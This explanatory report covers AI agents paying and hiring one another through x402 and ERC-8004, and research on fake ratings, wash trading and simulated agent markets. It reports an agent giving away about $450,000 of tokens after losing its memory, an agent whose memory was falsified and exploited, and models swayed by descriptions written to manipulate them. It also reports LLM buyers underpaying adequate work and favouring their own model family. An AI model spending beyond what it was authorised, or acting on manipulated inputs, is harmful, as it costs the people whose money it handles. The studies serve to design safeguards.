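In February 2026, Nik Pash, an employee of OpenAI, set up an agent called Lobstar Wilde with an account on X and a wallet containing $50,000. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, describes how the agent lost the money without being attacked.

Strangers created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and sent its wallet 52 million tokens, five percent of the supply. The agent began regularly answering people who begged for money on X. It would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, send it to them and post a remark about it.

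Then the agent's software crashed. One tool call had a name longer than the model provider's limit of 200 characters, so the provider rejected the whole conversation and Pash had to start a new one. The software normally prompts the agent to save important facts before it condenses a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. The agent picked up its habit of giving tokens away from those messages, but didn't learn that it already owned 52 million tokens.

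A man on X then asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana blockchain's currency) to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens, then checked its balance, mistook the entire balance for the tokens it had just bought, and sent it all.

An early press report, *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026), instead attributed the transfer to a software bug that sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens. That ratio is also consistent with Pash's account, since the 52 million tokens, if worth $250,000 as the article reported, were worth more than 800 times the $300 purchase. Pash's account is the better explanation because it is more detailed and he could read the agent's logs, though it rests on his word.

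Sources disagree about the size of the loss. Pash puts it at roughly $450,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents, gives $441,000. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes a post in which the agent valued the gift at a quarter of a million dollars. Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, also values the tokens at $250,000 when the agent sent them and reports that they later rose above $420,000. The higher figures probably use the later price.

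The recipient sold the tokens for about $40,000, because there were too few buyers for so many at once. Pash could hardly have sold them all at the quoted price either, so $40,000 is a better estimate than the quoted price of what he could have raised that day. Pash also says that the publicity increased trading and that the wallet, which earned a fee on every trade, ended the day with more than $300,000. Most agents that send money to the wrong person will not attract such publicity.

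The ElizaOS agent had a false memory, while Lobstar Wilde had no memory of its balance before the purchase. That balance was public on the blockchain. A few lines of ordinary code could have read it before the purchase, compared it with the balance afterwards and sent only the difference.

### Money wasted within the rules

An agent can also overspend without breaking a rule or misreading a number. Such losses are hard to document because each payment goes to the intended recipient for the intended amount. The busiest wallet on Base, for example, paid about $92,000 to a single address. The ledger would look the same whether those payments bought something valuable or somebody had forgotten to switch off a script.

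Lobstar Wilde's other spending shows that one principal may welcome payments that another would not. On the day of the accident, the agent also paid strangers $500 each for small tasks. One man sat at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without his phone, and a woman in Málaga asked someone on a beach what she was waiting for. Pash had told the agent to have fun and was delighted. A company would probably object if its purchasing agent did this, but the payments would pass the same technical checks.

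A company is more likely to waste money by choosing the wrong seller. Li and colleagues imitated a catalogue of x402 services and asked three models, MiniMax-M2.7, GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose from shortlists of up to ten. They added one invented seller to each of 12 categories and wrote its description to appeal to a language model. The models chose the invented seller 68.8 to 71.8 percent of the time.

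The researchers also added fake sellers with realistic but less carefully written descriptions. One such seller per category won 27.5 percent of the choices, and five together won 60.2 percent. A single well-written listing did better than five of these. The fake sellers did worse where they faced more competition. Five of them won at most a fifth of the choices in the crowded category of cryptocurrency services, but 93.3 percent in document generation.

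This experiment used invented sellers with no real services, and no money changed hands. It measures how easily a description sways the agent's choice, not how much a buyer would lose. Honest sellers write appealing descriptions too, but if the agent chooses mainly by description, a spending limit will not help it find the seller that does the best work.

Agents that sell can also lose money even when buyers follow the rules. Many language models produce hidden "thinking" text before they answer, and the seller has to pay for it. A buyer can ask a question that needs a lot of this text but has a short answer. Ling, Chen and colleagues prove that no price based only on the visible answer can both be fair to honest buyers and limit this abuse. Their proposed defences cut the cost of hidden text by 47 percent per request, with an overhead of 2.8 percent.

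### What the defences leave open

Missing security controls are the most common complaint in agent projects. Jin and colleagues used language models to sort 377 problem reports from 75 GitHub projects into seven categories, and security was the largest. Developers had responded substantively to 205 of the 376 problems whose outcome the researchers could trace, while 78 had no visible response. The counts measure what developers report, not how much money anyone has lost, but they suggest that many projects add controls late or never.

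When developers fixed authorisation problems, they typically separated the signing key from the rest of the agent, or added permission checks and confirmations. Separating the key protects against copying. ElizaOS already kept its key separate and the attack still worked, so permission checks matter more against manipulation.

A spending cap would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's gift if it had covered the right asset. But a limit written in dollars or USDC may not cover a token that strangers created last week, and a program that tries to value such a token in dollars must choose between its quoted price and what a sale would bring. Putting little money in the wallet would not have been enough either. Pash put in $50,000, and other people then sent the wallet tokens worth several times as much. Anyone can send tokens to a blockchain address, so the owner doesn't fully control how much the agent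 can lose.

A cap also allows small losses and does nothing to reveal them. If a false memory redirected the soft-drinks agent's payments and nobody noticed for a month, a cap of $20 a day would allow a loss of about $600, which is still much better than an empty account.

A list of approved recipients guards against redirected payments, since the thief's address would not be on it. Patlan and colleagues warn that this fails if an attacker can edit the list. A list of people would also work badly for the soft-drinks company, because each photograph may come from a different person. The agent could instead pay only into an approved escrow contract. A stranger then couldn't have the money sent straight to his own address, but he could still try to persuade the agent to accept a bad photograph.

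A mandate proves that an agent had permission to make a purchase, but the purchase can still be a bad one. Suppose the mandate allows $900 for a fridge, and the agent, misled by a product description, buys one for $890 when the same model costs $600 elsewhere. The order is within the limits and every signature is valid, but the company has overpaid by $290. A tighter mandate would prevent this loss, but the employee can write one only if she already knows what the fridge should cost, and finding that out was part of the agent's job.

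Human approval is the only one of these controls that covers all three kinds of failure. An employee would probably have questioned a gift of 52 million tokens, an unfamiliar address or a $500 payment for sitting at a monument. The approval request has to come from software outside the model, because a model with a false memory can wrongly conclude that it already has approval. The request also has to give the person approving it enough information to judge the payment, such as who will receive the money rather than just a string of random characters, or what other fridges cost as well as the chosen one.

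Approval also removes much of the speed that made the agent useful, so Patlan and colleagues regard it as a last resort. Requiring approval only for large payments and new recipients would probably have caught Lobstar Wilde's gift. It would not catch an agent that makes thousands of small, pointless purchases from a seller it has used before, so somebody still has to check periodically what the company received for its money.

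## How do agents find, judge and hire one another?

Suppose the soft-drinks company has collected its ten thousand photographs of shop fridges, and its agent wants to hire another firm's agent to check them for $50. Buying a directory record took one request and one payment. To hire a checker, the agent has to find candidates, agree a price, set the money aside, receive the answers, decide whether they are right, release the payment and leave a rating for the next buyer. The two agents have never dealt with each other, and hardly any company would sue a stranger abroad over $50.

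### Finding a candidate

An agent could search a company's catalogue, such as Coinbase's list of x402 sellers. ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, is a public alternative that agents can join without anyone's approval. It reached Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026 and defines three registries, each a smart contract.

The Identity Registry gives every agent a number and links it to a registration file. The file describes the agent and lists where other software can reach it, for instance through MCP or Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another. The Reputation Registry stores ratings, each a number with up to two labels for what it measures. The reviewer can link to evidence such as a payment record. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the work, with a deposit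 at stake, or supply a cryptographic proof that a computation ran correctly.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, and found no Validation Registry in use on any of the three chains. In September, Shen and colleagues likewise measured only identities and ratings, the two parts of the standard that had any activity.

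The three chains had 173,473 registered agents, but the soft-drinks company's agent could contact few of them. Only about 12,000 had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. They made up 3 percent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base. The study's abstract calls these services "live", but its measure includes any service listed in the file, even if nothing responds at the address, so the number of agents that a stranger could hire is probably lower.

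Many of the other entries are placeholders. More than half of the agents on Ethereum never had a registration file, and 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of the Ethereum entries. The top 1 percent of wallets there held 58.5 percent of the agents. Some large holders are platforms that register agents for other people, so concentrated registration doesn't prove that one party runs all the agents. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

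Agents' descriptions are not much help in a search. Xiong and colleagues found 98,702 agents with a usable description but only 14,530 different texts, and 50 texts covered more than three quarters of the agents. On BNB Smart Chain, 91 percent of the agents with a usable description advertised trading. A buyer who wants photographs checked would have to look past many trading agents with the same description.

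By 1 September, Shen and colleagues had counted 530,266 registrations on 16 chains. They identified two ways people inflate the number. On BNB Smart Chain, 264,877 addresses had registered about 1.2 agents each, a pattern that fits people opening many wallets in the hope of an airdrop (a free handout of tokens to early users). On Avalanche, 54 addresses had registered an average of 33.5 agents each. A limit on registrations per address would stop the Avalanche pattern but not the one on BNB Smart Chain.

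Jin and colleagues got a total of 386,665 identities from a public registry interface in August. Their figure for Base is lower than the one Xiong and colleagues found in May, so the two studies evidently count differently and can't be combined to measure growth. About 5 percent of the identities listed an MCP service. Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets linked to such identities on three chains, and 445 had sent at least one transaction that year. The transactions they could classify were nearly all token transfers, permissions to move tokens, and trades. The owners were using their wallets, but these transactions are not evidence that anyone was buying their agents' services.

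### Agreeing a price and locking up the money

Ethereum's *ERC-8183* specifies an escrow contract for jobs. It calls the design the Agentic Commerce Protocol, but it is unrelated to the OpenAI and Stripe checkout system of the same name. The client creates a job with a description, an expiry time and the address of an evaluator, who will decide whether the work is acceptable. The client then names a provider, agrees on a budget with it and deposits the money.

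The provider may also change the budget until the deposit arrives. The client therefore includes the price it expects in its deposit instruction, and the contract rejects the deposit if the price has changed. An optional extra contract, called a hook, can confirm that the chosen provider signed a bid at that price, but not that the client chose the best bid. The cheapest of the three agents, for example, may charge less because it doesn't look at the photographs.

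When the provider finishes, it submits a reference to the results. From then on, only the evaluator can accept or reject them. If it accepts, the contract pays the provider. If it rejects, the whole deposit goes back to the client, because the basic contract can't make partial payments.

The specification justifies this design on the grounds that the client cannot take the money back on its own once the provider has delivered. Its other rules weaken that protection a good deal. A client that names itself as evaluator can read the results, reject them and keep both the results and the money. If the evaluator does nothing until the job expires, anyone can trigger a refund to the client, even if the provider submitted on time. The client also chooses the hook, which can block the provider's submission or the evaluator's acceptance until expiry. In Buterin's 2014 example, a named judge settled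 disagreements between the two sides, whereas the basic ERC-8183 contract favors the client if the evaluator does nothing.

A careful provider can insist on an outside evaluator, read the hook before accepting the job, and ask to split a job of ten thousand photographs into ten jobs of a thousand. Splitting the job limits the provider's loss to a tenth of the work, and also gives the client ten chances to judge the work.

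### Checking the work

The hired agent delivers a file with ten thousand answers, and no simple program can tell whether they are correct. Other work is much easier to verify than to do. A program can run tests on software or check that a list is in order, then release the payment itself. ERC-8183 lets a smart contract act as the evaluator in such cases, for instance by verifying a cryptographic proof. Such a proof might show that the provider ran a particular image model on the photographs, but it would not show that the model can recognise a fridge.

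The company can check a sample of the answers, but a small sample can miss cheating. Suppose 3 percent of the photographs show no fridge, and the hired agent answers "yes" to all of them without looking. It will be right 97 percent of the time. If an employee checks 50 answers at random, there is a 22 percent chance that she finds no mistake and the agent gets paid. With 100 answers, the chance falls to 5 percent. A better test is to mix in 50 photographs that the company already knows contain no fridge, because an agent that always answers "yes" will get all 50 wrong. This works only for tasks where the company has some correct answers in advance, which it would not have for a market report.

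For most such work the evaluator would be another language model. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) tested how well models judge one another's work when payment depends on it. Its market had 25 agents, five on each of five small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT 5.4 Nano and GLM 4.7 Flash. Each agent had one of five skills, such as data science or web and media work. In each round, every agent received tasks it was not allowed to do itself. It collected sealed bids from the others, chose a contractor and inspected the result. The contractor was guaranteed half its bid, and the hiring agent decided how much of the other half to pay.

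The 234 tasks came from benchmarks with a scoring method, so the researchers could measure the quality of the work, but buyers could not see the scores. Buyers recognised excellent work and outright failures but were bad at judging work in between. For work that scored above 0 but below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. For adequate work, which scored at least 0.5, buyers still paid less than 95 percent of the agreed price in 14 percent of cases.

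Instructions to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce these disputes, which suggests that buyers often underpaid because they misjudged the work, not because they wanted to cheat. Larger models may judge better than these five, but they also cost more, which is harder to justify on a $50 job. Misjudgments could also hurt contractors more outside the experiment, because Diagon's contractors kept half their money whatever the buyer thought, while a contractor under the basic ERC-8183 contract gets everything or nothing.

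### What a rating is worth

After the job, the company's agent can record a rating, and the next buyer can look it up. Xiong and colleagues examined about 155,000 ratings on the three chains.

| Ratings up to 13 May 2026 | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
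| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no rating left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

A buyer would first have to work out what the numbers mean. ERC-8004 sets no scale, because its designers wanted developers to be able to record anything from uptime to customer satisfaction. On Ethereum, some ratings labelled "review" run from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, and on Base, hundreds of entries record revenue, so an average over all of these is meaningless.

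An agent's average rating is also easy to change. If an agent has *n* ratings averaging *m*, one new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* changes the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero, and the contract accepts numbers far larger than that.

If the registry rejected ratings outside 0 to 100, a cheat who wanted to raise an agent's average from *m* to *t* would need *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) ratings of 100, rounded up, where *n* is the number of ratings the agent already has. For example, an agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more to reach 90. Among agents in the registries whose ratings appeared to follow a 0-to-100 scale, the median agent below 90 needed only one more to reach it. The median cost of fabricating a good reputation is therefore the cost of one rating,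 which is 0.27 cents on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum. Destroying a reputation costs the same as long as the contract accepts extreme values.

The contract stops an agent's owner from rating the agent, but it recognises the owner only by address. The owner can open a new wallet, send it a little money for gas and rate the agent from there. Security researchers use the term "Sybil identities" for multiple accounts that one party runs and presents as independent.

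A rating is useful to a buyer when it is hard to get without doing good work. If a new identity costs almost nothing, a dishonest seller can praise itself as often as it likes. For $50, the price of the photograph job, it could buy more than 18,000 ratings on Base. It can also escape bad ratings by abandoning its identity and registering a new one. Buyers then have reason to distrust every newcomer, because they can't tell an honest new agent from a cheat with a new identity. Under ERC-8004, an owner can also transfer an identity and its history to somebody else, so a seller could buy a good record.

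#### How much of the feedback is fake?

To find Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues traced which address had first sent money to each reviewer, then which address had first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose money led back to a common source. A wallet company may fund many customers' wallets from one source, so a flag does not prove common control. The researchers therefore excluded smart contracts as funders, but a company can also fund wallets from an ordinary address.

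They found other evidence of automation. Groups of flagged reviewers moved from agent to agent, leaving the same scores with the same labels. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. On BNB Smart Chain, the 45 flagged reviewers made up 59.2 percent of reviewers there and produced 96.3 percent of the ratings.

Some of the flagged ratings do not look like sellers praising themselves. Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised its average by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and made almost no difference on Base. Many labels on Base concern risk, such as "contractrisk" and "counterparty". Some of the flagged accounts there could belong to automated services that scan agents and publish scores, which might be useful but do not come from customers. Only 6.2 percent of Base reviewers had ever sent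 the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses, though a reviewer could have paid from another wallet or in another way.

Later counts do not suggest that customers now write most of the ratings. Shen and colleagues counted 29,626 ratings on BNB Smart Chain through 1 September. If the two studies used the same counting method, the total had grown by fewer than 200 since May, while registrations there rose from about 90,000 to 324,000. On Gnosis, another chain, a single address had written every rating.

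It is harder to establish whether manipulated scores have cost anyone money, and Xiong and colleagues leave the question open. They calculate that the median attack on Base costs 259 times less than the median amount an agent's wallet received through x402, which was 70 cents. But few people would have reason to attack an agent that earned so little, and the comparison assumes that buyers choose agents by their scores.

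### Making ratings harder to fake

Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and proposed six changes. One is a common test for whether an agent is active, so that search tools can hide placeholder identities. The other five concern ratings.

The proposed fixes would give each label a fixed unit and range, so that star ratings and dollar amounts aren't averaged together. They would also replace the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which ignores extreme values, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. The median helps an agent with a thousand honest ratings, because a cheat would need about as many fake ones to outvote them. But rated agents on Base average about four ratings. A cheat could outvote four honest ratings with five fake ones, which would cost less than one and a half cents.

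Another proposal is to tie each rating to a payment or a completed task, which would shut out reviewers who have bought nothing. However, a seller could still buy from itself and get the money back. Proof of payment makes a fake rating costly only if part of the payment goes to somebody else, as a marketplace fee does.

The researchers therefore also want the cost of influence to rise with what is at stake. A reviewer might put down a deposit and lose it if a dispute succeeds, or a rating might count for more if the reviewer had paid more. Deposits are probably the strongest idea, but somebody has to decide the dispute. When the work is a batch of photographs or a market report, that person faces the same difficulty as the evaluator in the escrow contract.

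Their last proposal is to count all reviewers whose money comes from the same source as one reviewer. This would have removed most of the ratings on Base and BNB Smart Chain. It would probably also merge some strangers who use the same wallet company, and a patient cheat could evade it by funding each wallet from a different source.

Some developers have already made partial fixes. Helixa, for example, ignores the raw average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. This helps buyers who use Helixa, but it makes them rely on Helixa's scoring. ERC-8004 was supposed to let agents assess strangers without depending on a central intermediary.

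### Marketplaces with an operator

A company that runs a marketplace can refuse sellers, ban cheats and settle disputes. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace for agents, called OKX AI, in beta on 30 June 2026. An OKX representative described it as "Upwork for Agents", after the website where companies hire freelancers, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026).

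Developers use one half of the site to list agents with their services and prices. In the other half, agents post tasks and look for other agents to do them. A standard service, such as looking up a price, costs a fixed amount per request, and the buyer pays at once. For more complicated work, the buyer puts the money into escrow. The soft-drinks company's agent would pay per request for directory records and use escrow for the photographs.

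OKX built the marketplace on its own wallets and payment software. Its *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments* describes wallets that keep their keys in secure hardware and give agents session keys for signing. It claims that other protocols only let an agent pay for a service, while OKX's lets agents quote prices, hold money in escrow and handle disputes with one another. That comparison was premature, because the same page still marked escrow as "coming soon" at the end of May, and Ethereum had already published its escrow specification by March.

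OKX's marketing chief said OKX AI is intended for cryptocurrency developers who build AI applications and people who run a business alone and want to automate parts of it (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). So the agents that hire there would mostly be spending a small business owner's money. The executive also thought commerce by agents could become a trillion-dollar market within five years.

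There is much less evidence of actual use. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* reports that 50 providers of AI services took part in a closed trial before the launch. That is enough to test the software, but the number doesn't show how many jobs agents have given one another or whether anyone was satisfied. OKX also advertises 150 million users, but these are customers of the whole company, most of whom may never use the marketplace.

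The Paypers reports that agents on OKX AI build a reputation on the blockchain that they can take elsewhere. If OKX accepts ratings only from buyers with a completed job and keeps a fee from each job, a fake rating would cost more there than in the open registries. Sellers would have to trust OKX, though, because its power to ban cheats also lets it ban honest competitors.

### Whom agents hire in simulated markets

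Because little is known about real jobs, researchers have built artificial markets in which they can see everything. The simplest question to study there is whether agents choose good sellers. In the tests by Li and colleagues, one skilfully written description won about 70 percent of the choices, which gives reason to doubt that they do.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides an open-source environment for studying markets in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses. The customers' agents search, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and buy. Because the customer and business data are synthetic, researchers can measure how much each side gains, compare the agents with an ideal buyer, and test how manipulation and bias affect the outcome.

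Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, studied the sellers instead. In each of 100 rounds, a simulated platform listed 16 jobs, and every agent either bid for work or spent the round training to improve a skill. The platform scored each bid by multiplying the bidder's reputation, raised to the power 0.6, by the ratio of the client's budget to the bid, raised to the power 0.4. It then added some random variation and chose winners by score. Before the random variation, an agent with a reputation of 0.8 that asks for the full budget scores 0.87, while one with a reputation of 0.6 that asks for 55 percent of the budget scores 0.93, so the cheaper agent usually gets the job despite its lower reputation.

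Eight language models competed under this rule against two simple programs with fixed strategies. An equal split would have given each competitor 10 percent of the market. GPT-OSS-120B took 15.0 percent by bidding low. Its winning bids averaged 55 percent of the budget, and it won 93 percent of the time. GPT-5 came next with 14.2 percent, although its average reputation of 2.80 stars out of five was among the lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best reputation, 3.36 stars, and took 10.9 percent. Llama 4 Maverick won less than either of the simple programs. A buyer who cared mainly about quality would not have distributed the work this way. The researchers chose the formula, so the result shows how models try to win under it but not how an agent would choose as a buyer.

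The market's rules also changed how the sellers behaved. When Chiu and colleagues revealed the winning prices from the previous round, agents undercut one another and trained less. When they tied pay to the quality of the work, agents trained more, and clients got better value. That result favours paying by quality, but the platform in the simulation knew the quality exactly, while Diagon's buyers had to judge it and were often wrong.

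#### Would a few agents take all the work?

A popular software agent can accept a thousand jobs at once, unlike a photographer, who can visit only one shop at a time. Chiu and colleagues tested how this affects inequality in a market, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one participant has everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with a single type of job. It fell to 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own reputation score, because different agents could lead in different fields. These agents acted at random, so the experiment isolates the effect of the matching rules. In the contest between language models, no agent could dominate because each could take at most three of the 16 jobs in a round.

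In Diagon, where language models chose their trading partners, trade became less concentrated over 24 rounds. The Gini coefficient for final wealth was 0.33, compared with 0.42 when each agent did its own tasks. Agents also tended to hire those that had hired them. But when Liu and colleagues told agents which model each trading partner ran on, agents began to favour partners from their own model family, and trade between families fell sharply. Neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved. A market can therefore split into separate groups even when no single seller dominates it, and a disclosure rule that seems harmless can cause the split.

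More competition did not help either. The researchers normally replaced the poorest agent with a copy of the richest every six rounds. When they instead replaced three agents every three rounds, both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell.

Overall, the value of a completed task, less the computing cost, was 1.58 times as high in the market as when agents worked alone. But the researchers had set each reward at five times a reference cost, and higher still for difficult tasks, which left room for profit. Even then, contracts for a single task were not viable, because reading bids, choosing a contractor and judging the result used too much computing. Liu and colleagues had to bundle tasks in tens. Miller and Drexler made the same point about bookkeeping in 1988, and it suggests that agents will hire one another for batches of photographs before they do so for single ones.

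Diagon's agents also had better information about one another than a buyer on Base has. The market recorded what every buyer paid, and buyers with a record of paying in full tended to end up richer. The researchers conclude that a good reputation is profitable, although richer agents may also find it easier to pay in full. In the market that Chiu and colleagues built, reputations came from measured performance. A seller on Base can rate itself from a new wallet for 0.27 cents, which no agent in either experiment could do.

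## How much do AI agents really buy and sell?

The owner of a photo-checking agent can fake its customers as well as its ratings. He puts a few dollars into each of ten wallets, uses them to buy photo checks from his agent all day, and moves the money back at night. This is wash trading, which means making payments between accounts under common control to create the appearance of real demand. It costs him almost nothing, because the facilitator pays the gas fees and he gets his money back.

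He also has reasons to do this. Ling and colleagues point out that x402scan, a public index, ranks services by the number of payments they complete, and that promoters of several cryptocurrencies use x402's payment counts as a selling point.

His payments, the soft-drinks company's purchase of a shop's address, and payments from a simple script all leave the same kind of record on the ledger. The ledger doesn't mark x402 payments either, so Xiong and colleagues treat their count of them as an upper limit.

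Most methods of catching wash trading on exchanges flag behaviour that is normal for an agent. An honest agent may pay half a cent every few seconds, day and night, which would look suspicious if a person did it. A hundred wallets with one source of funds could belong to customers of a wallet company, though they also look like a fraud.

### Does the money go to anyone else?

Ling and colleagues, who work at universities in Hong Kong and mainland China, examined whether the money ever reached anyone outside the group of wallets that was spending it. A facilitator sends a payment to the seller and never returns it to whoever funded the buyer. If the seller's takings go back to the buyers' funder, somebody has made an extra transfer, which an honest seller has no reason to do.

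The researchers collected the USDC payments on Base that known x402 facilitators submitted between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. Over those 280 days, there were 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. The researchers grouped wallets that shared a funder that funded little else, or whose addresses shared a pattern of characters unlikely to occur by chance. They did not count a shared exchange as a link, because exchanges fund wallets for many unrelated people.

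The researchers called a payment "fictitious" if a wallet paid itself, or if both wallets belonged to a cluster that no money ever left. They called it "internal" if both wallets belonged to one cluster but some money did leave it. All other payments were "unattributed", because the researchers could not connect the buyer with the seller.

| x402 payments on Base over 280 days | Payments | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
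|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fictitious | 29.0 million | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | 87.2 million | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | 20.5 million | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

Three wallets account for most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves 27.1 million times in about two weeks in November 2025, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other.

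The largest internal cluster belongs to a payment service called lnpay. Its 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments, nearly a quarter of all the payments on Base, to one address and none to an outside seller. That address received $415,765 and sent $408,848 directly back to the wallets' funder. The cluster was not put in the fictitious group because of the $6,917 difference, which was also the operator's entire net cost.

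This doesn't prove that lnpay did anything dishonest. A company might do real work for its customers and use the blockchain to keep its internal accounts. Ling and colleagues make no claim about intent, although they loosely describe these clusters as operators paying themselves. They argue that internal entries, whatever their purpose, are not evidence of independent buyers.

A shared funder alone is weak evidence of coordination, so the researchers checked how much their estimate depends on it. The three largest clusters make up four fifths of the internal payments, and each shows at least one other sign of coordination. In one of them, 70 percent of the wallets made their first payment on the same day. Excluding every cluster without a second sign lowers the combined share of fictitious and internal payments from 85 to 72 percent of the total.

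#### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

The researchers estimate that independent demand is between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes all spending that is not provably fictitious, while the lower one includes only the unattributed money that reached a service in Coinbase's catalogue. Blockchain data cannot narrow this range.

The lower figure is uncertain. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that a buyer and a seller may be related even if they found no link, so real demand for the catalogue's services could be smaller. Total demand could be larger, though, because many honest sellers may never have listed themselves with Coinbase. The researchers also trained statistical models on people's judgements of 438 wallets, and a majority of the models classed 88 percent of the unattributed payers as probably manufactured. They treat this as a rough estimate because the people judging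 the wallets may have mistaken honest agents for fakes.

Ling and colleagues estimated that the gas for all these payments cost $355,583, or 0.8 percent of their face value. They based this on 39 transactions from a single day and gave a range of $96,000 to $554,000. A larger sample of 612 transactions lowered the estimate to $142,996, about a tenth of a cent per payment, which is close to what Bitquery found in August. The number of payments is poor evidence of demand because anyone could reproduce it for the cost of the gas.

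Total payments grew between October and December 2025, even though the number of wallets making them fell from 175,234 to 46,791, because the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920. Many of the October payments were made to create units of a new joke cryptocurrency called PING. The last big jump in payments, in June 2026, came from one wallet that started paying another.

### How much of the rest comes from agents?

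An independent buyer is not necessarily an AI agent. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) tried to separate the two. He wrote it for TRM Labs, which sells software for tracing blockchain payments and would gain from demand for the monitoring of agents. He started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. He then removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million.

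Hodge then applied two tests. Under the looser one, a buyer might be an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required the buyer to keep up this pattern for months, and either to appear in the ERC-8004 registry or to have paid more than one seller. Buyers that passed the looser test accounted for 7.5 percent of the $25.62 million, or about $1.9 million over roughly 16 months. Those that passed the stricter test accounted for 0.6 percent, or about $154,000. Hodge estimates that agents' spending in 2026 is only $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

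These figures estimate how many buyers behave as Hodge expects an agent to. He assumes that a real agent tries different services at different prices, and he admits that this excludes an agent with one job. The soft-drinks company's agent would fail both tests if it bought only $0.006 records. A simple script could pass the looser test by using a service that charges by the amount of work. According to Bitquery, for example, the busiest wallet on Base has paid its one seller 183,820 different prices, which suggests metered charging.

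Ling and colleagues also measured how unevenly payments were spread over 24 hours for each wallet with at least 50 payments, on a scale where 0 means a constant rate. The median was 0.08 for wallets in the fictitious group, 0.12 for those in internal clusters and 0.79 for buyers of services in the catalogue. The catalogue buyers, who are the most likely to be genuine, therefore tend to buy at particular hours. People are probably starting many of these tasks during their own day, which fits agents that spend an owner's money on request better than agents that shop by themselves around the clock. However, a script that runs once a day would produce the same pattern.

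### Why the totals differ so much

Bitquery, which sells the blockchain data it analysed, counted $2.59 billion in payments on five blockchains in August 2026. Jin and colleagues counted $639,049 on Base in the 30 days to 3 August. Bitquery's total is about 4,000 times as large but covers fewer than twice as many payments.

Most of the difference comes from three choices. A single contract on the Arbitrum blockchain, used to move USDC between blockchains, received 88 percent of the money Bitquery counted. One person sent $10 million through it. Without that contract, the total falls to $317 million, of which only $35.9 million was on Base.

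The remaining factor of 56 comes mostly from which payments on Base each count included. Jin and colleagues counted only those that known x402 facilitators had handled, while Bitquery counted every USDC transfer made by signed authorisation. About $7 million of Bitquery's total for Base went through an ordinary checkout system for merchants.

Ling and colleagues show how much this decision matters by applying five rules to the same blockchain over the same 280 days:

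- All USDC transfers sent by any address that ever submitted a signed authorisation: $42.3 billion.
- All USDC transfers by signed authorisation: $772 million.
- Those that a known x402 facilitator submitted: $44.1 million.
- Those that also reached a service in Coinbase's catalogue: $13.3 million.
- Those in which the researchers found no link between buyer and seller: $187,861.

A few large transfers cause much of the spread in the estimates. Payments above $1,000 make up 0.04 percent of all transfers by signed authorisation but 89 percent of their value. Someone can therefore make the market look large by citing the total value, or by citing the number of payments without their value.

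The same dollar can also count more than once if an address receives it and passes it on. In *Web3 x AI Agents*, Shen and colleagues examined one day's payments through an x402 contract on Base. Addresses that passed on at least 95 percent of what they received accounted for at least 42 percent of the value paid that day.

#### The $24 million on the website

Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* traces the most widely repeated monthly figure, the $24 million that Bloomberg reported for a 30-day period, to x402's own website. The data company Allium found only about $3 million on the blockchain for the same period. A filter from Artemis, another data company, removed wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles, leaving $1.6 million. Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, which invests in cryptocurrency companies, so he had no obvious reason to choose the smallest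 number.

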